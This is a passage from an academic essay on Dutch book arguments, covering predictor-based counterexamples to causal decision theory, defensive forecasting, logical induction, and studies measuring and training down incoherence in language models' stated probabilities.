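But he will buy a box if he follows causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the option with the best expected effects. He cannot now change what the seller did yesterday, so under this theory he should ignore what his choice would reveal about her prediction. Suppose he has credence p₁ that she predicted he would buy the first box, p₂ that she predicted the second, and p₀ that she predicted neither. His credence that the first box contains money is p₀ + p₂, and his credence that the second does is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 from one of the boxes, and he buys it.

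His coherence contributes to this mistake. He is certain that at least one box contains money, so coherence requires his credences for the two boxes to add up to at least 1. If his credence for each were only 0.3, he would be incoherent, but he would value each box at 0.90 and refuse to buy. Given how he makes choices, some incoherent beliefs would therefore serve him better than any coherent ones.

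The causal buyer can avoid the loss without becoming incoherent by changing how he chooses. Evidential decision theory evaluates each option using the credences the agent would have on learning that it had chosen that option. A buyer who follows this theory can have the same credences as the causal buyer, but he values whichever box he might buy at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so he keeps his money. He treats his own choice as the dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's market treats a customer's request, as news to consider before agreeing to a price. The causal buyer takes this news into account only after he has paid, when he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

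The example doesn't conflict with the converse Dutch book theorem, because the theorem assumes that accepting a bet doesn't change the agent's credence that it will win. Here, the buyer's credence that a box contains money drops to 0.25 when he picks it. The seller doesn't need more evidence than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to the seller, who never looks inside.

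They also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she won't offer him the boxes if he pays her 0.20.

| Monday | Tuesday | Buyer's net |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.20 | No offer | −0.20 for certain |
| Refuses | Buys a box | −0.25 on average |
| Refuses | Buys nothing | 0 for certain |

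The buyer would do best to refuse on both days. But on Monday, he knows that he will follow causal decision theory on Tuesday and buy a box, so he pays 0.20 to prevent this. Oesterheld and Conitzer blame the choice he would make on Tuesday, because someone who followed evidential decision theory on Monday would also pay if he expected to buy a box the next day. The buyer could avoid the certain loss by choosing a plan for both days on Monday and sticking to it, but this wouldn't help him with the original offer, which involves only one decision.

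Defenders of causal decision theory might reply that any theory does badly in some situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this, since a problem could reward agents for using a rival theory, just as Skyrms's generous bettor rewards incoherent prices. But a coherent agent who meets that bettor only misses a gain, whereas the causal buyer chooses to pay when he could have declined and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the case a devastating counterexample to the usual form of causal decision theory, and add that it would be odd to follow Dutch book arguments as far as maximizing expected utility but no further.

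The defender could change the theory so that it recommends only "ratifiable" options, which still look best once the agent knows it will choose them. None of the three options is ratifiable here. If the buyer knows he will take one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will take neither, both look worth buying. Caie's agent had the same trouble with its credences, but unlike that agent, the buyer has a good option, which is to buy nothing. He can reach it by being more cautious. Suppose he acts like the committee that trades only if no member expects to lose. If one member thinks the first box is probably empty and another thinks the second is, he buys neither.

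He could also try to be unpredictable. If he chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, the box would contain the money half the time, and he would gain 0.50 on average. But the seller can profit even if she predicts him correctly only 60% of the time, by putting 2.40 in the boxes instead of 3. A causal buyer who doesn't randomize still expects to gain at least 0.5 × 2.40 − 1 = 0.20 from one of them, but his average return is 0.4 × 2.40 − 1 = −0.04. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

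The buyer can lose money even if he has a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. Causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking the box that looks best, so a buyer who follows the theory may never toss it. A seller who can see him toss it could also respond by emptying both boxes. Tossing the coin then has a negative expected value, so the buyer picks a box himself, and the seller can make money from him as before.

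## Can an agent protect itself against every bettor that reacts to its prices?

The seller with the two boxes made money because she could predict how the buyer would react to her offer. Likewise, an agent that knows how a bettor will react to each price it might post can look for a price at which the reaction does it no harm. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer prove in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005) that such a price always exists if the bettor's stakes vary continuously with the price, without jumps.

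### A price that leaves the bettor nothing

In each round of their game, the bettor first announces a rule S. If the agent's price for a ticket on A is p, the bettor will buy S(p) tickets, or sell them if S(p) is negative. The agent then announces p, and finally A turns out true or false. The bettor gains S(p)·(1 − p) if A is true and −S(p)·p if it is false. The agent chooses its price as follows:

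- If S is zero at some price, it announces that price, and the bettor doesn't trade.
- If S is positive at every price, it announces 1. The bettor then pays 1 for tickets that return at most 1.
- If S is negative at every price, it announces 0. The bettor then gives its tickets away.

These cases cover every continuous rule, because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between. The bettor therefore never profits, even if an adversary decides whether A is true after seeing the price.

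Suppose S(p) = 0.7 − p, which might be the rule of a bettor with credence 0.7 in A.

| Agent's price | What the bettor does | Bettor's gain if A is true | Bettor's gain if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | buys 0.3 tickets | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| 0.70 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | sells 0.2 tickets | −0.02 | +0.18 |

The defensive price of 0.70 guarantees only that the bettor gains nothing, and the agent can announce it without having any opinion about A. If the agent has an opinion, another price may be more profitable. With credence 0.9 in A, for example, it would do better to announce 0.80, because the bettor would then sell it 0.1 tickets for 0.01 less in total than the agent thinks they are worth.

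This defence works even against the friend who has seen how the coin landed. After heads, she would have to announce that she will buy at every price, so the agent would post a price of 1 and lose nothing. The stock exchange dealer needed two prices because it had to post them before it knew whether the customer wanted to buy or sell. Here the agent learns the bettor's rule first, so one price is enough. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Takemura with a 2004 result that the agent is safe even if it learns the bettor's rule one round at a time, rather than for the whole game in advance.

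The agent can also defend itself while keeping its prices coherent. Suppose it posts p for a ticket on A and 1 − p for a ticket on not-A, and the bettor buys s of the first and t of the second. The bettor gains (s − t)(1 − p) if A is true and −(s − t)p if A is false, the same as if it had bought s − t tickets on A alone. The agent can therefore use the same method as before. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves a general version for many quantities at once, in which the agent must choose prices that are weighted averages of the possible outcomes. For bets on propositions, these are the coherent prices.

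### When the stakes jump

The method fails against a bettor that buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price, because that bettor's stake is never zero. Vovk and colleagues discuss a construction by the statistician Philip Dawid in which each proposition, much like Caie's proposition B, is true exactly when the agent's price for it is below 0.5. The bettor then gains at least 0.50 in every round.

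The agent is safe again if the bettor switches gradually from buying one ticket at a price of 0.49 to selling one at 0.51. The bettor's stake is then zero at 0.50, so the agent posts 0.50. The bettor makes nothing, even though the proposition is false and the agent's price is badly wrong. Requiring the stake to vary continuously with the price in effect limits how precisely the bettor can read the price.

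If the bettor can read the price exactly, the agent can choose its price at random. Vovk derives this method from the continuous one in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007). If the agent adds a small random amount to its price, the bettor's *average* stake changes smoothly with the agent's intended price, even if the stake jumps between exact prices. For a single proposition, the agent needs to randomize between at most two prices.

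Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to post 0.49 or 0.51, and the bettor buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51. Whether A is true or false, the bettor gains 0.51 half the time and loses 0.49 half the time. It makes 0.01 per round on average, and the agent can reduce that average as much as it likes by moving the two prices closer together. Unlike the noise discussed earlier, this randomness is deliberate. But it only helps if the truth of A doesn't depend on which price the coin selects. If A is true exactly when the posted price is below 0.5, the bettor gains 0.51 every time.

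### Safe prices can be useless

An agent can be safe from a bettor and still have terrible forecasts. A bettor might check only whether the agent's prices for rain have been too low or too high on average. It buys tickets on rain if they have been too low and sells them if they have been too high, with the same stake at every price. The agent can then defend itself by announcing a price of 1 or 0 every day. Its errors cancel, so their running total never exceeds 1 and their average after a thousand days is at most 0.001. But the agent claims to be certain every day, and it may often be wrong.

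A more demanding bettor checks each range of prices separately, for example whether it rains on about 30% of the days when the price is near 0.30. Defending against this bettor makes the agent *calibrated*. But if it rains on 30% of all days, the agent could be calibrated by posting 0.30 every morning without looking at the sky. To prevent this, the bettor has to look at the clouds as well as the prices and bet on any pattern the agent has missed. The quality of the agent's prices therefore depends on the skill of the bettor it defends against.

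Vovk and colleagues tested a simple version on a computer. At each possible price, the bettor adds up the agent's past errors, giving more weight to errors at similar prices, and stakes that amount. The agent finds a price at which the stake is zero by halving an interval ten times. On a thousand simulated coin tosses, its prices were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n trials. When a thousand zeros followed, the agent's prices dropped fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule would still have given about 0.25 at the end.

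### The cost of checking coherence

An agent can easily keep its prices for A and not-A coherent, but with more propositions it can be hard even to tell whether the prices are coherent. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in each of three statements about X and Y.

| Case | "X or Y" | "X or not-Y" | "Not-X or Y" | Tickets that pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y are both true | true | true | true | 3 |
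| Only X is true | true | true | false | 2 |
| Only Y is true | true | false | true | 2 |
| Neither is true | false | true | true | 2 |

At least two of the three statements are true in every case, so a bettor can buy all three tickets from the agent for 1.80 and collect at least 2. But any two of the credences are coherent on their own, so a bettor who compared only two statements at a time would find nothing wrong.

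With n letters there are 2ⁿ cases. The credences are coherent if we can assign probabilities to these cases that add up to the credence in each statement. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether this is possible *probabilistic satisfiability*, and it is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, but that a solution is easy to check once we have one. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives both halves of the argument:

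- *Solutions are easy to check.* If the credences are coherent, a short list of cases and their probabilities is enough to prove it. For K credences, K + 1 cases will do.
- *The problem is hard.* If every credence is 1, the question is whether all the statements can be true together. This is the satisfiability problem of ordinary logic, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that the probabilistic problem stays NP-complete even for some kinds of statements for which the ordinary problem is easy. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) calls it surprising that adding probabilities to logic makes the problem no harder in general, and describes how the difficulty grows when the constraints may use more complex operations.

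These results are about the worst case, and existing programs solve many particular instances. Even so, the results make it unreasonable to demand full coherence from an agent with limited time. They also limit the bettor. A bettor with no more time than the agent will overlook many Dutch books.

### Traders with limited time

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the all-knowing bettor with many limited ones, called traders. The agent has to price every sentence of a mathematical language, including unproved conjectures. No program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem, so the agent can't just set the price of every theorem to 1. Instead, it receives a growing list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters.

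Every day the agent posts its prices and the traders buy and sell at them. A trader's orders may depend on that day's prices, but only continuously. The trader must also be *efficiently computable*, which means the time it takes to compute its trading rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this particular limit on computing time isn't crucial to the definition.

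We value a trader's holdings in every case that the theorems on the list haven't yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the agent if its losses stay below some fixed amount in all these cases while its best possible gain grows without limit. An agent meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 4.50, the price of the nine tickets it bought before then. From day 10 on, every ticket is worth 1, so the trader's profit is 5 on day 10, 50 on day 100, and grows without limit, which means the agent violates the criterion.

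A trader can also profit from tickets that never pay out. Suppose "P or Q" has a proof, but neither P nor Q does. The trader buys ten tickets on P at 0.20 and ten on Q at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "P or Q" is on the list, at least one of P and Q is true in every remaining case, so the trader's tickets are worth at least 10.

The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books, because it permits a sure profit of any fixed size. But it is strong enough to make the prices coherent in the limit. Each price must converge, since a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. Suppose P and Q are incompatible and their prices converge to 0.4 and 0.2, while the price of "P or Q" converges to 0.5. Once P and Q are proved incompatible, a trader could use the three-bet Dutch book for additivity every day, making about 0.10 each time. This would exploit the agent, so the prices can't converge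 to those values. A similar argument shows that the price of every theorem must approach 1. The proof uses the same Dutch books as before, but the trader must be able to repeat each one indefinitely.

The prices also become approximately coherent before the agent can check the facts. Imagine a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input n. On day n, the agent prices the three possible outputs for input n, though the program may still have years to run. As n grows, the sum of these three prices approaches 1, even though the agent may have no idea which output is right. If the sum stayed away from 1, a trader could profit from the pattern.

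### How the construction works

An agent can defend itself against many traders at once by posting a price at which their trades cancel. Suppose that at price p one trader buys 0.7 − p tickets and another buys 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their combined stake is 1.1 − 2p, which is zero at 0.55, so the agent posts that price. The first trader buys 0.15 tickets and the second sells 0.15, so one will gain what the other loses. If every trader can lose only a limited amount, then none can gain an unlimited amount.

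Garrabrant and colleagues apply this idea to infinitely many traders:

1. The agent makes a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit. A program that runs out of time makes no trade that day. The kth trader joins on day k.
2. It gives each trader a budget b and scales down any order that could make the trader lose more than b in a case not yet ruled out. It runs a separate copy of each trader for every budget 1, 2, 3 and so on.
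3. It adds all the orders into one, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, all the traders together can lose at most 2.
4. It looks for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) on day n, however the facts turn out.

The last step is defensive forecasting for many sentences at once. An adjustment raises the price of every sentence the combined order would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it can't gain. The agent finds a close enough approximation by trying one set of prices after another.

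The combined order therefore gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 over all time. Since the other traders' weighted losses are at most 2, trader k with budget b gains less than 3·2^(k+b) from the day it joins. This bound is finite, so no trader exploits the agent, but for the twentieth trader with a budget of 1 it is about 6.3 million.

The agent here knows the traders' programs and computes prices against them, whereas in ordinary Dutch book arguments the bettor knows the agent's credences and computes a book against those. The agent therefore needs more computing power than any of the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't meant for practical use and describe its running time as abysmal.

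### What the criterion permits on any given day

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent would still satisfy the criterion if someone ruined its beliefs on day 23 by setting every price to 0. On that day, a trader could get a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A for nothing and be sure to collect 1. The agent's prices could be incoherent in any way on any finite number of days without violating the criterion, so no actual agent could violate it within its lifetime. We can still use the criterion to judge whether a *method* of setting prices is a good one, if we imagine the method running forever.

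We also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence, the day by which its price must be close to 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could use that program to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026) considers a single day's bets and limits the bettor to books that involve at most k propositions linked by given rules of logic. For a fixed k, an agent can check in a reasonable time (polynomial in the number of propositions) whether such a bettor could guarantee a profit above a given amount. Raising k makes the test stricter, until passing it requires full coherence. The agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A fails at k = 2. The agent with credences of 0.6 in the three statements about X and Y passes at k = 2 but can fail at k = 3, where a bettor can make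 0.20 on three tickets. Dragonevskiy presents the mathematics as standard and claims only the link to bounded bettors as new.

But the number of propositions isn't a very good measure of how hard a book is to find. The book against someone with credence 1/1,001 in each of a thousand propositions, exactly one of which is true, takes a thousand tickets, but finding it requires only addition. The book against a mathematician with credence 0.9 in an unproved theorem takes one ticket, but finding the proof may take centuries. Dragonevskiy avoids the second problem by fixing in advance which logical relations count. It seems better to measure the time a bettor needs to find the book, as Garrabrant and colleagues do, but to apply the limit to the credences an agent has now.

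A Dutch book argument can then justify a modest coherence requirement using an adaptive bettor with no more computing power than the agent. The agent should remove any incoherence it could find with a reasonable amount of work, and it shouldn't keep repeating a mistake that follows a simple pattern, since even a slow bettor will eventually learn to profit from it. This requirement rules out credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, but not the mathematician's 0.9. To justify requiring all of an agent's credences to obey the axioms at all times, we would need a bettor with unlimited computing power. Only an agent with the same power, such as Hájek's idealized agent, could be expected to meet that stronger requirement.

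## Can language models' stated probabilities be exploited?

Anyone can ask a language model for the probability of rain or a recession, and then ask a hundred related questions. A bettor can treat the answers as prices for bets and search them for a Dutch book. Researchers now do this with imaginary money. They also need to know how large the guaranteed loss is, because a model whose answers violate the axioms by 0.001 is open to a Dutch book just as surely as one whose answers violate them by 0.30.

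### The size of a Dutch book

Guaranteed profit is the most a bettor can be certain to win per unit staked, where buying or selling one unit bet counts as a stake of 1. Suppose the agent states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n propositions. The bettor buys bᵢ tickets on proposition i, with a negative number for selling. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if proposition i is true in case j, and 0 otherwise. The guaranteed profit is then the largest number t for which some choice of stakes satisfies

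b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t in every case j,

|b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

Without the second condition, the bettor could double its profit by doubling every stake. This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximize and the limits on the choices are all linear. Standard software solves it quickly if the list of cases is short.

| Credences | Profit from the book | Tickets | Guaranteed profit | Nearest coherent credences |
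|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in A, 0.5 in not-A | 0.10 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.550, 0.450 |
| 0.4 in P, 0.2 in Q, 0.5 in "P or Q" | 0.10 | 3 | 0.033 | 0.367, 0.167, 0.533 |
| 0.6 in each of the three statements about X and Y | 0.20 | 3 | 0.067 | 0.667 in each |

In every row, the guaranteed profit equals the largest change to any one credence when the set is made coherent in a way that keeps that largest change as small as possible. Dragonevskiy credits this result to earlier work by De Bona and Finger and by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane.

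To see why it holds, imagine an opponent who tries to keep the bettor's average gain down by choosing a coherent forecast r₁, …, rₙ. The average gain under this forecast is b₁(r₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(rₙ − pₙ). If the bettor moves first, the opponent does best by putting all the probability on the bettor's worst case, so the bettor gets its guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts its whole stake on the proposition where rᵢ and pᵢ differ most, and gains that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the nearest coherent forecast, the one that makes the largest difference as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in a game like this, so the bettor's best guaranteed profit equals the largest difference between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent forecast.

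The largest profit that a bettor can guarantee against an incoherent agent is also the margin the agent needs to protect itself. If that profit is d, the agent can avoid every Dutch book by buying at d below its stated probability and selling at d above it, because a single coherent forecast then lies between its two prices for every ticket.

The measure's one drawback is that it records only the largest adjustment, so fifty faults of 0.05 in unrelated questions give the same guaranteed profit as one. Adding questions can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so we should compare models only on the same questions.

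### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on stock returns. They picked 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each day, giving 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, and asked for the probability that the return would fall in each of the 14 combinations of one, two or three ranges. With the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers.

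In the basic version, the model answered each question in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers. An agent that remembers buying the first ticket of a Dutch book can refuse the second, but a model in a fresh session has no memory of the first, so it answers like a myopic agent no matter how well it could otherwise plan.

In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one:

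| Return | Balance of the three prices | Tickets on the narrow ranges return | Bettor pays out on the wide range | Bettor's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +0.0111 | +0.3333 | −0.3333 | +0.0111 |
| Between 0 and 1 | +0.0111 | +0.3333 | −0.3333 | +0.0111 |
| Outside both | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | +0.0111 |

This is the three-bet book for additivity again, with a total stake of 1. To make its answers additive, the model would have to raise the first two by 0.0111 and lower the third by the same amount.

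The models were asked for forecasts, with no mention of trading, and no money changed hands. Andrews and Sarkar later calculated what a bettor could have won by treating the answers as posted prices. Their imaginary bettor is adaptive, meaning that it sees all the answers before choosing its stakes. A bettor that had to choose without seeing them might sell the two narrow tickets and buy the wide one, which would guarantee a loss of 0.0111.

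The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The average guaranteed profit against it was 0.0021, and the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain this, since the models answered to four decimal places, which could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199, almost a hundred times as much. The 13 models in between included much newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

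Accuracy varied far less, with the forecasts' average squared error, or Brier score, ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. We should expect some of this difference, because the error that incoherence adds grows with its square, as the loss did when prices were random. If a model's credences in A and not-A are each 0.002 too high, correcting them lowers its average squared error by only 0.000004. If they are each 0.20 too high, correcting them lowers it by 0.04. So a bettor who reads the model's answers can find faults that hardly affect accuracy.

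The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This doesn't show that coherence makes forecasts accurate, since a generally better model might do better on both. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which could improve their accuracy scores.

### Linked questions, wording and coffee

Andrews and Sarkar next asked about two stocks on the same day, including joint questions such as whether both returns would fall in given ranges. Adding the joint questions raised the average guaranteed profit by about 0.0024. Because extra questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. In a linked set, four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-stock probabilities. The other sets spread the joint questions out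 so no such sum was complete. The linked sets gave a guaranteed profit about 0.001 higher, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of about 0.002.

The prompt's wording also affected coherence in these tests, which used only GPT-OSS-120B. Answers became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. They became much less coherent when the prompt told the model to count the past returns itself, start from those proportions and then use its judgment, perhaps because that judgment varied between sessions. Naming the company made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline had a larger effect.

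Andrews and Sarkar added notes that had nothing to do with the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes they tried increased the guaranteed profit, some of them about tenfold. The two that increased it most were an expression of optimism and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

A user's optimism might be weak evidence about a stock, so a model could reasonably change its forecast. But a coherent forecaster would adjust all its answers together, because the same note appeared with every question. Suppose a model would give 0.30 to a rise and 0.70 to no rise without the note, and the note pulls each answer halfway towards 0.70. The answers become 0.50 and 0.70, and the guaranteed profit increases from 0 to 0.10.

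Asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers reduced the incoherence only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five attempts. So the incoherence isn't mainly the kind of noise that protected the person with credence 0.75 in both heads and tails. A bettor could ask once, write down a list of fixed offers, and usually find the same prices later.

Asking all 14 questions at once reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero. The model may reason coherently when it sees the related events together, but *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model can also make a list of probabilities coherent by simple arithmetic, whatever it would have said about each item separately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, but models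 often broke basic rules of probability across separate conversations. People usually ask one question at a time, so the separate sessions seem the fairer test of the answers they will get.

### Checks on other kinds of forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models' forecasts on questions about politics, science and other news. They wrote ten checks, each for a different rule. One requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, another requires two phrasings of the same question to get the same answer, and a third requires the probability of "P and Q" to equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P.

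Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence by the profit a bettor can guarantee when trading with a market maker that moves its price after every trade. If the bettor moves the price of a ticket from p to q, it gains ln q − ln p if the proposition is true and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. An agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A gives the bettor a sure profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10, so a measure based on guaranteed profit per unit staked would rate them the same. Paleka and colleagues wanted a measure that treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious, much as the logarithmic score does.

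OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. Across the models tested, failures on the check for "P and Q" correlated strongly with poor accuracy (0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions). For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing it is little evidence by itself that a model forecasts well.

The newest models do better on simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that their probabilities for a set of exclusive possibilities nearly always added up to about 1. The problems appeared when the models had to infer a hidden cause. In one example, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them is a newspaper, which may be careful or careless. The correct probabilities are:

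| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| The newspaper is careful | 0.258 |
| The plant closes, if the newspaper is careful | 0.114 |
| The plant closes, if the newspaper is careless | 0.374 |
| The plant closes | 0.307 |

The last answer must equal 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374. If a model gives a different number when asked directly, a bettor can exploit the gap with bets that are refunded if the newspaper turns out to be of the other kind.

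GPT-6.1 Sol missed this equality by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 missed it by 1.9. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and these two models averaged 0.08 and 0.12. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, averaged 0.37 in log-odds, which is about 9 percentage points for a probability near 0.5.

Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate gaps that changed with the wording from gaps that stayed. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging across wordings would reduce it. More of Gemini's gap would remain. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came third, used about 16,900. The study is a single-author preprint with only 90 test items in its main comparison, so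 the exact ranking may not hold up.

### Training a model against a trader

Paleka and colleagues tried to reduce incoherence without training, by asking a model related questions and adjusting its answers until they agreed. The adjusted answers did better on the rule used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably do better on other rules or become more accurate. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty during training. The program calculates this penalty from the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need correct answers. He stresses that coherence alone isn't enough, because a coherent model can still have terrible beliefs.

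Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training to predict text can itself make a model incoherent. Suppose two authors write equally often, and one always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. Of the first author's texts, 60% are formal, compared with 40% of the second's. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim probability 0.60 when asked formally and 0.40 when asked casually. A bettor can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.40, sell an identical one for 0.60 and make 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind won't remove the incoherence, because the model already predicts perfectly.

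Style is evidence about the author, so the model may have done nothing wrong. Dragonevskiy replies that style stops being evidence once a user chooses it, because the user's tone has no bearing on whether the claim is true. This seems right if we want the model's own forecast. But if we ask it to imitate two people, we shouldn't expect their probabilities to agree. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one fixed role and testing whether its probabilities are coherent within that role.

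Dragonevskiy's experiments used much smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and took the models' credences from the probabilities they gave to answers such as "yes" and "no". Within one question format, the typical guaranteed profit was below 0.05, the level at which Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project. But the same models often gave different answers to a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question about the same fact. For bets across these two formats, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.02 to 0.15.

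In the first training experiment, the smallest model learned facts under a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader that could use two propositions at a time. The median guaranteed profit on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the facts alone. But in two of the four runs, the model collapsed. Its answers were consistent with one another but no longer tracked the truth, and it did no better than chance on a simple reasoning test. Dragonevskiy found that a model could collapse either by giving everything a probability of 0.5 or by giving extreme answers that were consistent with each other but had nothing to do with the facts.

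The first kind of collapse also shows how few inconsistencies the trader could detect. If a model gives 0.5 to each of three mutually exclusive possibilities, a bettor who sells it a ticket on each, paying 1 if that possibility occurs, makes at least 0.50. A trader who can bet only on a statement and its negation finds no guaranteed profit, because the model gives 0.5 to both.

The second version added a penalty for squared error on statements whose truth was known, and eight of ten runs avoided collapse. A later experiment removed the trader but kept this penalty:

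| Training | Median guaranteed profit on negations | Average guaranteed profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and error penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, error penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

So the error penalty explains part of the improvement on negations, but only the trader made the two formats agree. Accuracy on new facts was about the same with the trader (0.848) as without either addition (0.832). Dragonevskiy also replaced the perfect trader with a small network that had to learn which bets were profitable. At first it put about half its budget on real Dutch books and half on fake ones, but by the end it put 75% on real ones.

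The method worked on a second family of models, but it was less stable on a larger model with 7 billion parameters. One of four runs on that model collapsed, though a few trial runs with different settings didn't. Even before training, the larger model was almost certain of most of its answers, so some of its apparent coherence may have been overconfidence. The paper is a single-author preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its experiments used questions built from templates. Dragonevskiy also kept the record of the planned tests instead of filing it with an outside registry.

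Rewarding accuracy may also reduce incoherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts and found that it failed fewer of Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training didn't target coherence. But better calibration may not be enough. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that common ways of improving calibration left incoherence unchanged. Models had less confidence on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time.

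### Is a stated probability a belief?

All these bettors react to numbers that a model produces, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that the numbers may not correspond to beliefs. A language model does assign probabilities, but it assigns them to pieces of text. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) point out that the probabilities of the texts "A" and "not A" must add up to less than 1 if the model gives any other text a nonzero probability. We therefore can't simply read a model's credence in A from how likely it is to write "A", although the model could still *state* coherent probabilities.

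Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In separate sessions, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. If a model's stated probability captured everything the model had worked out about the patient, then once we knew that probability, learning the model's decision would not help us predict whether the patient was ill.

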